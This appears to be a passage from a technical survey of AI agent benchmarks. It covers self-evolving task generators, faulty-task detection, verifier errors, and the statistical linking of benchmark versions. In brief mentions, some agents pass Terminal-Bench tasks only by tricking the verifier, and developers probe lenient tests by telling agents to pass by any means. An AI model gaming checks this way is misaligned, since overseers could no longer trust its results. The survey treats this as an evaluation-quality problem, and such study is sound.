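*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes CUA-SEE, a system that creates tasks in desktop applications such as browsers and spreadsheets. The system uses agents' results in two ways. One part makes a shared benchmark harder and extends it to new software features, and the other tests for the limits of a particular agent.

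To find these limits, the system rates tasks from 0 to 5 on seven demands, such as precision or the number of steps in a procedure. The next task is more demanding after a clear success and less demanding after a clear failure. If an agent passes at level 2 and fails at level 4, the next test would naturally be at level 3. Wang and colleagues treat crashes and setup errors as invalid results rather than failures. When a result is ambiguous, the system repeats or simplifies the test.

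On the shared benchmark, the average score of five agents fell from 60.6 in the first round of new tasks to 47.5 in the fourth, while the average number of steps rose from 27.4 to 39.3. The decline wasn't steady for every agent. Kimi K2.6 rose from 64.8 in the first round to 66.6 in the second before falling to 53.6. Because the scores include partial credit, they don't show the full drop in completed tasks. Kimi K2.6 fully completed 89% of the original tasks, 41% of those in the first round and 19% of those in the fourth.

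Finding an agent's limits depends on accurate scoring, because one wrong verdict can make the next test harder when it should be easier, or the reverse. The system's verifiers agreed with human judgements 84% of the time, so any estimate of a limit should be based on several results.

### Why a constant pass rate hides progress

If a control loop works perfectly, the target model's score never changes. A simple formula from test theory shows why. Let θ be a model's ability and b a task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The chance of success is

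P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. If a model's ability rises from 1 to 3 and the loop raises the difficulty from 1 to 3 to keep the pass rate at 50%, the model's score stays the same despite its improvement. On a benchmark fixed at difficulty 1, its score would have risen from 50% to 88%.

When the pass rate is held constant, progress shows up in the difficulty settings. If airline requests with three actions once gave a pass rate of 50%, and a newer model's pass rate falls to 50% only at five actions, the increase from three to five shows the improvement. This works only if the other parameters stay the same. BeTaL's designer can change several at once, and a longer request with fewer passengers may be harder or easier than the one before. ATAD and EvoProbe have no such numerical settings to compare.

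Other models' scores on such a benchmark are informative only relative to the target model. A model that scores 60% where the target model scores 50% is better at these tasks. If the developers tune the benchmark to a stronger target model, the same model may score 40% without having become worse. The developers can instead keep the same target model and let scores rise, but then the benchmark will eventually saturate.

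Falling scores are just as hard to interpret when both the tasks and the models change, because harder tasks can outweigh improvements in the models. To separate the two effects, developers have to hold either the tasks or the models constant. The EvoProbe comparison used the same eight models in both rounds, so its lower scores reflect a difference between the tasks.

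## Checking that generated tasks are solvable and correctly scored

False difficulty may arise because the task statement leaves out something the solver needs, the environment makes the work impossible, the stored answer is wrong, or the verifier rejects valid solutions. Developers can check for these faults in several ways, but each method misses some of them.

### What each check can detect

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty task from BIXBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. The instruction asks for all genes whose activity differs significantly between groups of samples. The reference solution first removes two samples, KL3 and WL3, which the instruction doesn't mention. An agent that follows the instruction analyses different data and may well get a different answer.

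Running the reference solution would not reveal this fault, because the stored answer is that program's output. Replaying recorded steps, as TRACE does, can reveal invented or outdated tool results, but it would also miss this fault, because every step would succeed again, including the removal of the two samples.

If a solver that sees only the task statement reaches the stored answer, the statement is probably sufficient, unless the solver guessed or remembered the answer. If the solver fails, the task may be faulty or just hard.

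Comparing several solvers, as BenchEvolver does, helps to tell these cases apart, but their agreement is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Two solvers that each misread 10% of statements will both misread the same statement only 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies of one model and share every misreading.

A reviewer who has the instruction, the solution and the tests can compare them directly. All five language models that Tu and colleagues used as reviewers noticed the missing samples, which the task's expert reviewers had overlooked. But people noticed other faults, such as thin tests, more often than models did. When OpenAI had engineers and agents examine suspicious tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, thin tests were the engineers' most common choice of problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the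 agents.

Most of these checks look for reasons correct solutions might fail. To find tests that are too lenient, developers can submit an empty solution or tell an agent to pass by any means available. The empty solution catches only the crudest errors and would not, for example, expose the missing password check in the SSH key task.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
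| Running the reference solution | Missing files, a broken environment, tests that reject the author's own solution | An incomplete statement, tests that reject other valid solutions |
| Submitting an empty solution | Tests that pass without any work | Tests that accept incomplete or wrong work |
| Replaying recorded steps | Invented or outdated tool results | A second valid answer, an unstated assumption |
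| Solving from the statement alone | Missing information | Whether a failure comes from a fault or from difficulty |
| Comparing independent solvers | A wrong stored answer, an ambiguous statement | Mistakes that all solvers share |
| Review by a language model | Contradictions between instruction, solution and tests | Some conventions of the field, faults that appear only when the task runs |
| Human review | Unreasonable requirements, thin tests | Assumptions that reviewers share with the author |

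### Why filtering for failure collects faulty tasks

A formula generalises the earlier example of 1,000 candidate tasks. Suppose a share f of the candidates is unsolvable, and models solve a share p of the sound ones. If a developer keeps only unsolved tasks, all the faulty ones remain, along with a share 1 − p of the sound ones. The faulty share among the unsolved tasks is therefore

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p))

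With f = 5%, this gives:

| Share of sound tasks that models solve (p) | Faulty share among unsolved tasks |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 98% | 72% |

Suppose a fraction f of generated tasks is faulty, and models fail all of these but solve a fraction p of the sound ones. If the filter keeps only tasks that models fail, the ratio of faulty to sound tasks after filtering is f/(1 − f) × 1/(1 − p). This ratio doubles each time models halve their failure rate on sound tasks. Adding models to the target panel, or giving them more attempts, also raises the ratio if a task is kept only when every attempt by every model fails.

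To measure this concentration, researchers need a benchmark on which people have rechecked every item, not just the ones that models fail. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that meets this condition, though it is not an agent benchmark. According to the main recheck, 11.1% of the labels on its 50,000 validation images are wrong. In one test, all 66 image classifiers were marked wrong on the same 1,892 images. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are what a filter for hard images is meant to find.

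These numbers also show where the formula is too simple. About 1.6% of the correctly labelled images defeated all 66 classifiers, so p was about 98.4%, and the formula predicts a faulty share of 88%. The measured share was lower because classifiers sometimes chose the wrong label that the benchmark counted as correct. If q is the share of faulty items that models "solve" in this way, the formula becomes

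f(1 − q) / (f(1 − q) + (1 − f)(1 − p))

Here q was about 79%, which brings the result down to 61%. Filtering for failure concentrates faults whenever q is smaller than p.

Careful selection afterwards may undo the damage. ImageNet-A contains photographs that one classifier got wrong, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. One annotator, checking blind, found wrong labels in 10% of a sample, about the same as in ImageNet. The classifier also had only 200 classes to choose from, and Guo found that such restrictions weaken the concentration. The error rate was higher in ImageNet-Hard, which kept images that another model failed in 324 different crops. Even after 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed, 32% of the images it took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

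For agent tasks, the best evidence comes from the development of Terminal-Bench 3, a newer version of the command-line benchmark. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined its records of 639 tasks. No agent had honestly passed 125 of them, meaning without tricking the verifier. They sorted these tasks as follows:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
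| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by tricking the verifier | 4 |
| The records did not show whether the task was solvable | 21 |
| The reference solution worked and no such fault appeared | 78 |

At least 26 of the 125 unsolved tasks, or 21%, therefore had a demonstrated fault. All 18 attempts at one unsolved task broke down before the agent could do any real work, so its pass rate of zero is not evidence that agents lacked the ability to solve it. Another task's pass rate of zero is evidence of missing ability, because its reference solution worked and agents typically produced about 275,000 tokens in each failed attempt.

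The 78 remaining tasks may still be unsound. For 53 of them, the records contain only one run of the reference solution, which can't show whether the tests would accept a different valid solution. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues therefore call these tasks candidates and say that their label does not prove they are intrinsically hard.

### Whether to require some successes

Keeping a task only if at least one attempt succeeds removes impossible tasks, but it also limits difficulty to roughly what current models can do. Under Agent-World's rule of at least two successes in five runs, a sound task that the agent solves 10% of the time has only an 8% chance of being kept. The rule discards most of the tasks that would keep a benchmark useful for the next generation of models.

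A task can also be unsound even if a model succeeds on it. In Guo's data, at least one of the 66 classifiers matched the wrong label on about 79% of the mislabelled images, so a rule requiring one success would have accepted those images. Chance matches should be rarer when an answer is a number or a program. But if a model wrote the answer key, similar models may make the same mistake and appear to succeed. Contamination can also produce successes, as OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified.

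*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) tests the rule on tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. Raters who had not seen the pass rates identified 142 tasks with tests that reject correct fixes, about 28% of the set. Agents had never solved 57 of these, so dropping every unsolved task would remove only 40% of the faulty ones. The other 85 would stay because agents sometimes passed them, presumably when a fix happened to match the details the tests required.

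More than half of the unsolved tasks had this fault. But dropping all the unsolved tasks would only reduce the share of tasks with the fault in the whole set from about 28% to about 20%, and could also remove up to 56 tasks without it.

Partial hints like those in TASTE avoid this conflict between solvability and difficulty, but they don't correct a wrong answer key, because they come from the same stored solution.

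### Audits by language models

Language models can also check a task by comparing its parts, without solving it. Tu and colleagues gave models each task's instruction, reference solution, scoring script and environment settings, and asked them to list contradictions and omissions. They began with ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed. The audit found 12 defects that the creators later confirmed.

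In one task, the agent was instructed to analyse "ecg_1000hz.csv", but the reference solution read a different file. In another, it was instructed to list drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the scoring script checked for ordinary drug names such as "Foscarnet". An agent that followed either instruction exactly would fail. The instruction and the code it conflicts with each look reasonable on their own, which may be why repeated human review missed the mismatch.

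The audit itself found the 12 defects, so they can't be used to estimate how many faults the method misses. BIXBench allows a fairer test because independent experts had revised 17 of its 50 tasks, correcting 24 issues, 21 of which were missing information in the instruction. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of the 24 exactly. Together, five models identified 20, or 83.3%, for less than $15.

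People still have to sort through the results. The five models made 383 reports on these 50 tasks, including duplicates. Tu and colleagues spent less than an hour reviewing the 272 reports that matched none of the experts' corrections. Five groups of these reports showed strong signs of further faults in the tasks. Most of the others raised issues such as scoring risks, debatable scientific choices and minor clarifications. A generator that automatically rejected every task with a report would therefore lose many usable tasks.

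Detection at this level would help a self-evolving benchmark but still leave many faulty tasks. Suppose that 5% of the candidate tasks are faulty and models solve 98% of the sound ones. If an audit removed 83.3% of the faulty candidates, and the benchmark then kept only tasks that models fail, about 30% of the remaining tasks would still be faulty, down from 72% without the audit, even if the audit removed no sound ones.

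*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest audit so far, covering 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks appear in the announcements of leading models, and the others come from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The audit system, Auto Benchmark Audit, used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect each task's files for problems in the instruction, the environment and the scoring.

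To separate ambiguity from difficulty, the auditor is instructed to consider whether most of five experienced developers could write a solution that passes the tests if they saw only the task statement. A task that is hard but clear gets a severity of 0. A gap that a competent developer could close with some work gets 1, and a gap that no expertise could close gets 2, which counts as a major issue. The audit found at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The share with major issues was 13.2% in maths, 14.1% in coding, 20.6% in agent and tool-use benchmarks, and 42.2% in safety benchmarks.

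People reviewed 56 of the major findings and judged 73% correct and 91% at least partly correct. If those rates held across all benchmarks, about 19% to 23% of tasks would have real major issues. But the reviewed findings came from only 12 well-known benchmarks, so the error rate could be different elsewhere.

The audit also misses many faults. It flagged 57 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 21 of them as major, but OpenAI's engineers had confirmed faults in about 82, so it must have missed at least 25. Records of agents' attempts helped the auditor flag more tasks with major issues on the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both with and without them. On Terminal-Bench 2, it identified 14 of 21 issues that the benchmark's maintainers had independently fixed. Without the records, an audit cost roughly $0.60 per task.

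### How much the scores change

Wang and colleagues report that removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8% when they removed all flagged tasks, and to 84.1% when they removed only those with major issues.

A higher score doesn't prove that the removed tasks were faulty, since removing sound but hard tasks also raises scores. In these comparisons, the auditor could see records of the agents' failures, so it might have mistaken some hard tasks for faulty ones. Wang and colleagues point out that the auditor also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, which makes this mistake less likely to explain the whole increase but doesn't rule it out. A separate manual check gives stronger support for the auditor's findings. It covered 25 major findings from SWE-bench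 Verified that drew on such records, and 92% were correct.

The rankings changed too, though less than the biggest moves suggest. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems stayed the same, while one system rose eight places and another fell eight. After the removal, the systems in places 4 to 15 scored between 87.5% and 88.3%, a gap of at most four tasks, so even a small change can reorder them. On Terminal-Bench 2, Codex with GPT-5.5 stayed first, but several systems below it moved five places or more.

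Errors affected scores less in Guo's study. About a third of the labels he checked in ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images were wrong, but rescoring models on the objects actually present changed the best model's accuracy by only about one point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. The number of faulty items is therefore a poor guide to how much they distort comparisons between models.

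### Suspicious patterns of right and wrong answers

Models' results can also reveal faulty questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the benchmark reveals about a model's ability, the chance of success on each question follows the test-theory formula given earlier, which depends only on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Better models are then more likely to succeed on each question, and models that answer one question correctly should tend to answer others correctly too.

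A question that breaks this pattern should be checked. For example, if the five weakest of ten models answer it correctly and the five strongest don't, its answer key may be wrong. Truong and colleagues calculated how strongly success on each question correlated with success on every other question, averaged the results for each question, and sent reviewers the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where this method worked best, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) were faulty.

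Some faults were in the scoring rather than the questions. One GSM8K problem asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, which is $7. The scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models that wrote prices the way the question did were marked wrong. Some models looked weak at ordinary arithmetic because of how they formatted the answer.

The method is more useful after a self-evolving benchmark is released, once many models have attempted its tasks and some have succeeded. Truong and colleagues had results from 40 to 91 models per benchmark and recommend using 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, whereas BenchEvolver's target panels have two models each and EvoProbe's has one. If every model fails a task, its results don't vary, so no correlation can be calculated. The method therefore provides no information about tasks kept by a filter that requires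 every model to fail.

A sound question may also be flagged if the benchmark tests several abilities. A model may be strong in one ability and weak in another, so results on that question may correlate negatively with results on the rest. Truong and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a reason for expert review, not as proof that the question is faulty.

### Correct work that counts as failure

Tasks can be faulty, but a verifier can also make mistakes on individual attempts. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded failures of agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Two language models judged every attempt from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people independently judged 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

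| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Valid work rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 150 | 16 | 7 |

The agent was not at fault in 15.3% of the failures. The verifier rejected valid work in 10.7% of failures, and the task was broken in 4.7%. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a simulated computer that had no battery. AssistantBench's tasks use the live web, where agents ran into search errors and CAPTCHAs.

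Errors of this size can change a score noticeably. If an agent's recorded pass rate is 40%, but 10.7% of its recorded failures were successes, its true pass rate is about 46%. The sample is too small to correct scores on any one benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for the overall share of wrong verdicts is 10.4% to 22.0%.

As agents improve, a larger share of their recorded failures are correct attempts that the verifier wrongly rejected. Suppose a verifier rejects 5% of correct attempts and never accepts an incorrect one. Wrong verdicts would make up about 5% of recorded failures for an agent that works correctly half the time, and 31% for one that works correctly 90% of the time. If a generator uses the stronger agent's recorded failures to write harder tasks, those tasks would often be based on correct work.

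The judgements themselves are uncertain. On the 104 attempts that both groups of people and both models reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer. Removing the screenshots reduced the number of wrongly rejected attempts from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other. Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, so their results don't show how often verifiers accept bad work.

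### From human-written tasks to generated ones

These audits mostly concern tasks that people wrote or adapted from human work. Experts produced the tasks in ScienceAgentBench and BIXBench, and most of the questions Truong and colleagues examined come from exams, textbooks or human-written exercises. People also designed the five computer-use benchmarks, although some of their tasks come from templates. For SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, programs turned human bug reports and code changes into tasks. The 168 benchmarks audited by Wang and colleagues include both human-written and generated tasks, and the overall results don't separate the two.

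The error rates therefore don't transfer directly to self-evolving benchmarks, but some of the individual results in that audit offer a rough comparison. The auditor found major issues in 35% of the tasks it sampled from SWE-bench-Live, which a program collects from recent code changes, and in 4% of those from SWE-bench Verified, which people had screened. The audit clearly missed many faults in SWE-bench Verified, but the large gap suggests that automatic collection without human screening leaves more faults.

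In maths benchmarks, the way questions are generated seems to affect how many are flawed. Reasoning Gym generates questions and answers with code, and only 3% of its sampled questions had major issues. In NaturalReasoning, where a language model wrote the questions from existing texts, 59% did. OMEGA also uses code, but its rate was 17%, so computing the answer doesn't guarantee that the question is clear. These benchmarks differ in many other ways, and nobody designed them for this comparison.

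The formula for the concentration of faults applies to any source of tasks, because it depends only on the share of candidate tasks that are faulty and on how often models pass faulty and sound tasks. Each check also has the same limits whatever the source.

One cause of faults probably carries over to generated tasks as well. Tu and colleagues suggest that task authors become so used to their own solution that they no longer notice the choices it contains. A model that writes a task statement from a finished solution may likewise leave such choices out. For example, the solution may fix which samples to drop or how to round, and the model may not recognise that a solver needs to be told.

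## Comparing scores across versions

If one agent scores 60% on the first version of a benchmark and a newer agent scores 50% on the second, the percentages alone don't show which agent is better. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* points out that an average score depends on both the model's ability and the test's difficulty.

To separate the two, developers need an anchor, something that stays the same in both versions. According to *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), educational testing typically uses common questions or common test-takers. The equivalents for agent benchmarks are anchor tasks, which appear in both versions, and anchor agents, which attempt both versions.

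### A benchmark that changes alongside its agents

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single anchor agent. Its agents write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. All run on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also rewrites their prompts, tools and working procedure. In each of 15 generations, the system adds up to three new agents and tests them on 76 tasks. The best agent in each generation is called its champion.

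The tasks come from three levels: simple statements that the researchers wrote, competition problems from miniF2F, and harder university competition problems from PutnamBench. The first agent solved about 52%, 18% and 0% of the available tasks at these levels, respectively. The first version of the benchmark contained 27, 46 and 3 tasks from these levels, and the agent solved 28 of those 76.

After each generation, a program updates the benchmark:

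1. If the champion solved 30% of the tasks or fewer, nothing changes.
2. Otherwise, the program retires up to six tasks that every agent in that generation solved, starting with the lowest level.
3. It replaces each retired task with one from the next level if the champion's pass rate on the current level is at least 0.70, and with one from the same level if not.
4. It counts each new task as unsolved and recalculates the pass rate before the next replacement.

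The benchmark gets harder in small steps. For example, if a champion has solved 20 of the 27 tasks on the lowest level (74%) and the program retires six of the solved tasks, the first replacement comes from the next level. That leaves 19 of 26 tasks solved on the lowest level. After four such replacements, 16 of 23 remain solved, just under 70%, so the last two replacements come from the lowest level again.

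The champion then attempts the new version, and the program uses its two scores to update a difficulty coefficient, c, which starts at 1:

new c = old c × (champion's score on the old version / champion's score on the new version)

If the champion solved 42 tasks on the old version and solves 38 on the new one, c rises from 1 to 1.11. The program multiplies every agent's score on the new version by c, so the champion's adjusted score stays the same. The adjusted scores help determine which agents the system copies and modifies next.

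Over the 15 generations, c rose from 1.00 to 3.17. To measure progress independently, Li and colleagues tested selected agents on 244 other miniF2F problems that never changed and were not used for selection. The first agent solved 12.7% of these, and the best later agent solved 45.1%. In a second run, in which the 76 tasks stayed the same, the better of two tested agents reached 32.0%.

The difference between the runs is weak evidence that changing the benchmark helps. Each run was done only once, and the researchers tested nine agents from the changing benchmark but only two from the fixed one, so the changing run had more chances to produce a high score. An agent from generation 2, when c was still 1.11, had also already scored 38.9%, more than the fixed run's best agent. Most of the improvement therefore came before the benchmark had become much harder.

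The results also make it possible to check the coefficient against the fixed test:

| Agent | Score on its own version | c | Adjusted score | Score on the fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 36.8% | 1.00 | 37% | 12.7% |
| Generation 2 | 61.8% | 1.11 | 69% | 38.9% |
| Generation 9 | 32.9% | 2.07 | 68% | 11.9% |
| Generation 13 | 29.0% | 3.17 | 92% | 40.6% |
| Generation 15 | 30.3% | 3.17 | 96% | 45.1% |

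The last agent's unadjusted score is lower than the first agent's, although it solved more than three times as many problems on the fixed test. The coefficient corrects this. But the agents from generations 2 and 9 have almost the same adjusted score, even though the generation 9 agent did less than a third as well as the generation 2 agent on the fixed test, and slightly worse than the first agent. The generation 9 agent may have improved on kinds of tasks that the fixed test doesn't include, but the adjusted scores don't show the large decline on miniF2F problems.

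The choice of anchor may have inflated c. A champion has the highest score in its generation, and part of that score is usually luck, so it will tend to do worse on a second run even if the tasks are no harder. Li and colleagues note that the model's output varied on borderline problems even at settings meant to remove randomness. The coefficient rose 11 times, and because each update multiplies the previous value, an excess of 2% per step would inflate the final value by 24%.

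### Why one coefficient can't fit every agent

Even a perfectly measured coefficient would misjudge most agents. Item response theory, the standard statistical approach to linking educational tests, shows why. The formula given earlier for the chance of success comes from this theory, which often adds a slope, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is ability and b is difficulty. The slope, which is 1 in the earlier formula, determines how quickly the chance of success rises with ability.

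Suppose a = 1, all tasks in the old version have difficulty 0, and all tasks in the new version have difficulty 1. An anchor agent of ability 1 scores 73% on the old version and 50% on the new one, so c = 73/50 = 1.46. The table applies this coefficient to two other agents.

| Agent | Ability | True score on old version | Score on new version | New score × 1.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 0 | 50% | 27% | 39% |
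| Anchor agent | 1 | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| Stronger agent | 2 | 88% | 73% | 107% |

The stronger agent gets an impossible score of 107%, 19 points too high, and the weaker agent's score is 11 points too low. The correct multiplier depends on the agent. In this example, it approaches 1 for very strong agents, which solve nearly everything in both versions, and about 2.7 for very weak ones. Applying one agent's multiplier to every agent therefore exaggerates the differences between them. In the Lean benchmark, c was so high by the end that an agent solving 24 of the 76 tasks would have had an adjusted score above 100%, and the best agent solved 23.

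The solution is to add a constant on the ability scale instead of multiplying the scores. With a = 1, the formula can be turned around to give

θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

For the anchor agent, this value falls from 1 on the old version to 0 on the new one, so the new version is harder by 1. The stronger agent's 73% on the new version corresponds to a value of 1. Adding the difference of 1 gives 2, which converts back to the correct 88%.

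TRACE's results allow a rough test with real agents, because the same four models attempted the original GAIA tasks and the first round of harder ones. Dividing each model's original score by its new one gives coefficients from 1.33 for Kimi K2 to 1.93 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5-Mini scored 26.0% on the new tasks, which converts to about 35% with Kimi K2 as the only anchor and 50% with Gemini. Its actual score on the original tasks was 45.5%. On the ability scale, the new tasks were harder by 0.87, 0.78 and 0.84 for three of the models but by only 0.37 for Kimi K2. With about 73 new tasks, each of these figures has a standard error of roughly 0.35, so Kimi K2's lower figure could be due to chance. Averaging over several anchor agents reduces such errors.

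The calculation still treats all tasks in a version as equally hard. Tasks vary, so a more exact analysis estimates each task's difficulty separately, and often its slope too.

### Linking versions with anchor tasks

Anchor tasks let developers compare agents across versions without running the older agents on the new version. The developers first estimate how hard the old tasks are from many models' results, then include some of these tasks in the new version as anchors. A new agent's results on the anchors show its ability on the old scale, and its results on the other tasks show how hard those are.

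In the opening example, suppose the old tasks have difficulty 0 and the newer agent solves 73% of the anchors among them. Its ability is then about 1, compared with 0.4 for the older agent, which scored 60% on the old version, so the newer agent has improved. Since it scored 50% on the new version, the new tasks have a difficulty of about 1. The older agent would have solved about 36% of them.

A reliable link needs many anchors. With 30 anchors, the newer agent's estimated ability has a standard error of about 0.4, which is too large to detect an improvement of 0.6 with confidence. With 100 anchors, the standard error falls to about 0.23.

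*Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, tested this approach by adding existing question sets one at a time to a growing collection, keeping the estimated properties of the earlier anchor questions fixed each time. Re-estimating everything after each addition takes more computation as the collection grows. It also shifts the scale, so older ability estimates no longer match newer ones.

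With 100 anchors per set, the method predicted a model's full score to within 2–3 percentage points. On a collection of six sets, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the true one. Averaging scores on 100 random questions gave 0.91, so the statistical model made the ranking only slightly more accurate, and its main advantage is that it provides a common scale.

Habba and colleagues made clearly more accurate predictions when their anchor questions represented the whole set than when they picked the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, because those clustered in a narrow range. A self-evolving benchmark should therefore keep some easy tasks as anchors, even though its acceptance rule would normally reject them.

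The method also needs results from many models. On the collection of six sets, predictions were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at around 100, although 25 were enough for the MMLU subjects. EvoProbe has results from eight models. The method's experiments used ordinary question sets in random order, so they don't show how well the links hold when each new version is much harder than the last.

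*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends a scale with newly generated prompts. The prompts test behaviours such as following detailed instructions and resisting pressure to agree with a user. Nine reference models attempt a set of anchor prompts 40 times each to establish the scale. A new model then attempts anchor prompts, whose difficulties stay fixed. If its ability lies outside the range that the nine models cover, a search program creates new prompts that the new model passes about half the time. The nine reference models also attempt these prompts, and their pass rates are used to place the prompts on the old scale.

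This last step gets harder as models improve. If the best reference model has an ability of 2 and a new prompt has a difficulty of 6, the model has a 1.8% chance of success on each attempt and about an even chance of failing all 40. Prompts of difficulty 8 or 10 would usually produce 40 failures too, so that result would show only that the prompt is very hard. A benchmark that keeps getting harder therefore has to add newer reference models while the older ones still succeed sometimes. Each new set of reference models is then linked to the one before it, and the errors in those links accumulate.

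### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same idea to combine entirely different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They treat a whole benchmark like one large task, with a difficulty D and a slope α, and give each model a single capability, C:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

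Their data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models link their results. For example, if model X was tested only on an old benchmark and model Z only on a new one, the scores of a model Y tested on both show how the two benchmarks compare, so X and Z can be compared too. A program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. The current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

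The scores alone don't determine the scale. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The slope is needed to convert scores between tests that react differently to the same improvement. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and one with an index of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same improvement raises the score by 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so how much improvement a 10-point gain in score represents depends on the test's slope.

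The index treats each new version of a benchmark as a separate test. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, has two versions, and the first had an error rate of 43% on its lower three tiers. Epoch AI adjusts for this by rescaling the scores so that the highest possible score becomes 100%, which turns a score of 40% into about 70%. If a model was tested on both versions, only its score on the second counts. The index therefore doesn't use these models to compare the two versions directly and has to link them through other tests.

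When scores are calculated jointly, a model's score may shift as results for other models are added, which is the drawback Habba and colleagues tried to avoid. This can happen with Epoch AI's index, according to its *FAQ*, so comparisons over time should use values from the same edition of the index.

Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the hardest new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests, because most scores are near zero, where the curve is almost flat. A self-evolving benchmark would have the same problem if every model failed most of a new version.

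### When one ability is not enough

The index is based on the assumption that a single number can describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true, but it works fairly well in practice. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their formula explained 71% of the variation on average. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The correlation was only slightly lower for pairs from different categories (0.68) than for pairs from the same category (0.79). Epoch AI also notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones.

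The misses follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the combinations of benchmarks that explain most of the differences between models. The first, a general capability, accounted for about half of the variation. The second separated agent tasks from vision and advanced maths, and the models with the highest values were all versions of Claude. Its statistical significance was borderline, but it matches the misses.

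Specialised models can distort the links between tests. Suppose that the only models tested on both a new coding benchmark and an older maths benchmark are unusually good at coding. The coding benchmark will then look easier than it is for other models, and a model tested only on this benchmark will get an index that is too low. The same error occurs within a self-evolving benchmark if a new version tests a partly different ability.

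Separate scales for different fields avoid some of this. In Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, for example, a model might score 160 in maths and 155 overall, which means it does better on maths benchmarks than on others. But Epoch AI scales each field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so these scores can't show whether models are improving faster in maths than in programming.

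It is also unclear why one number works as well as it does. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests two explanations. Models may have an underlying general ability, or companies may be improving many separate abilities at once, for example by buying training data for each field. If the second is right, links based on past models could fail once companies concentrate on different fields.

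### Opponents instead of tasks

Competition between agents is another way to keep a test difficult, because the opponents improve along with the models. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), a game inspired by the television show *Survivor*, seven agents with anonymous names try to persuade each other over five elimination rounds. In each round, the agents talk in private, make a short speech to the group and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two.

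The ratings come from 999 games with 49 models. Each model i has a skill λᵢ, and its chance of winning a game is

P(i wins) = λᵢ / (sum of the skills of all seven players)

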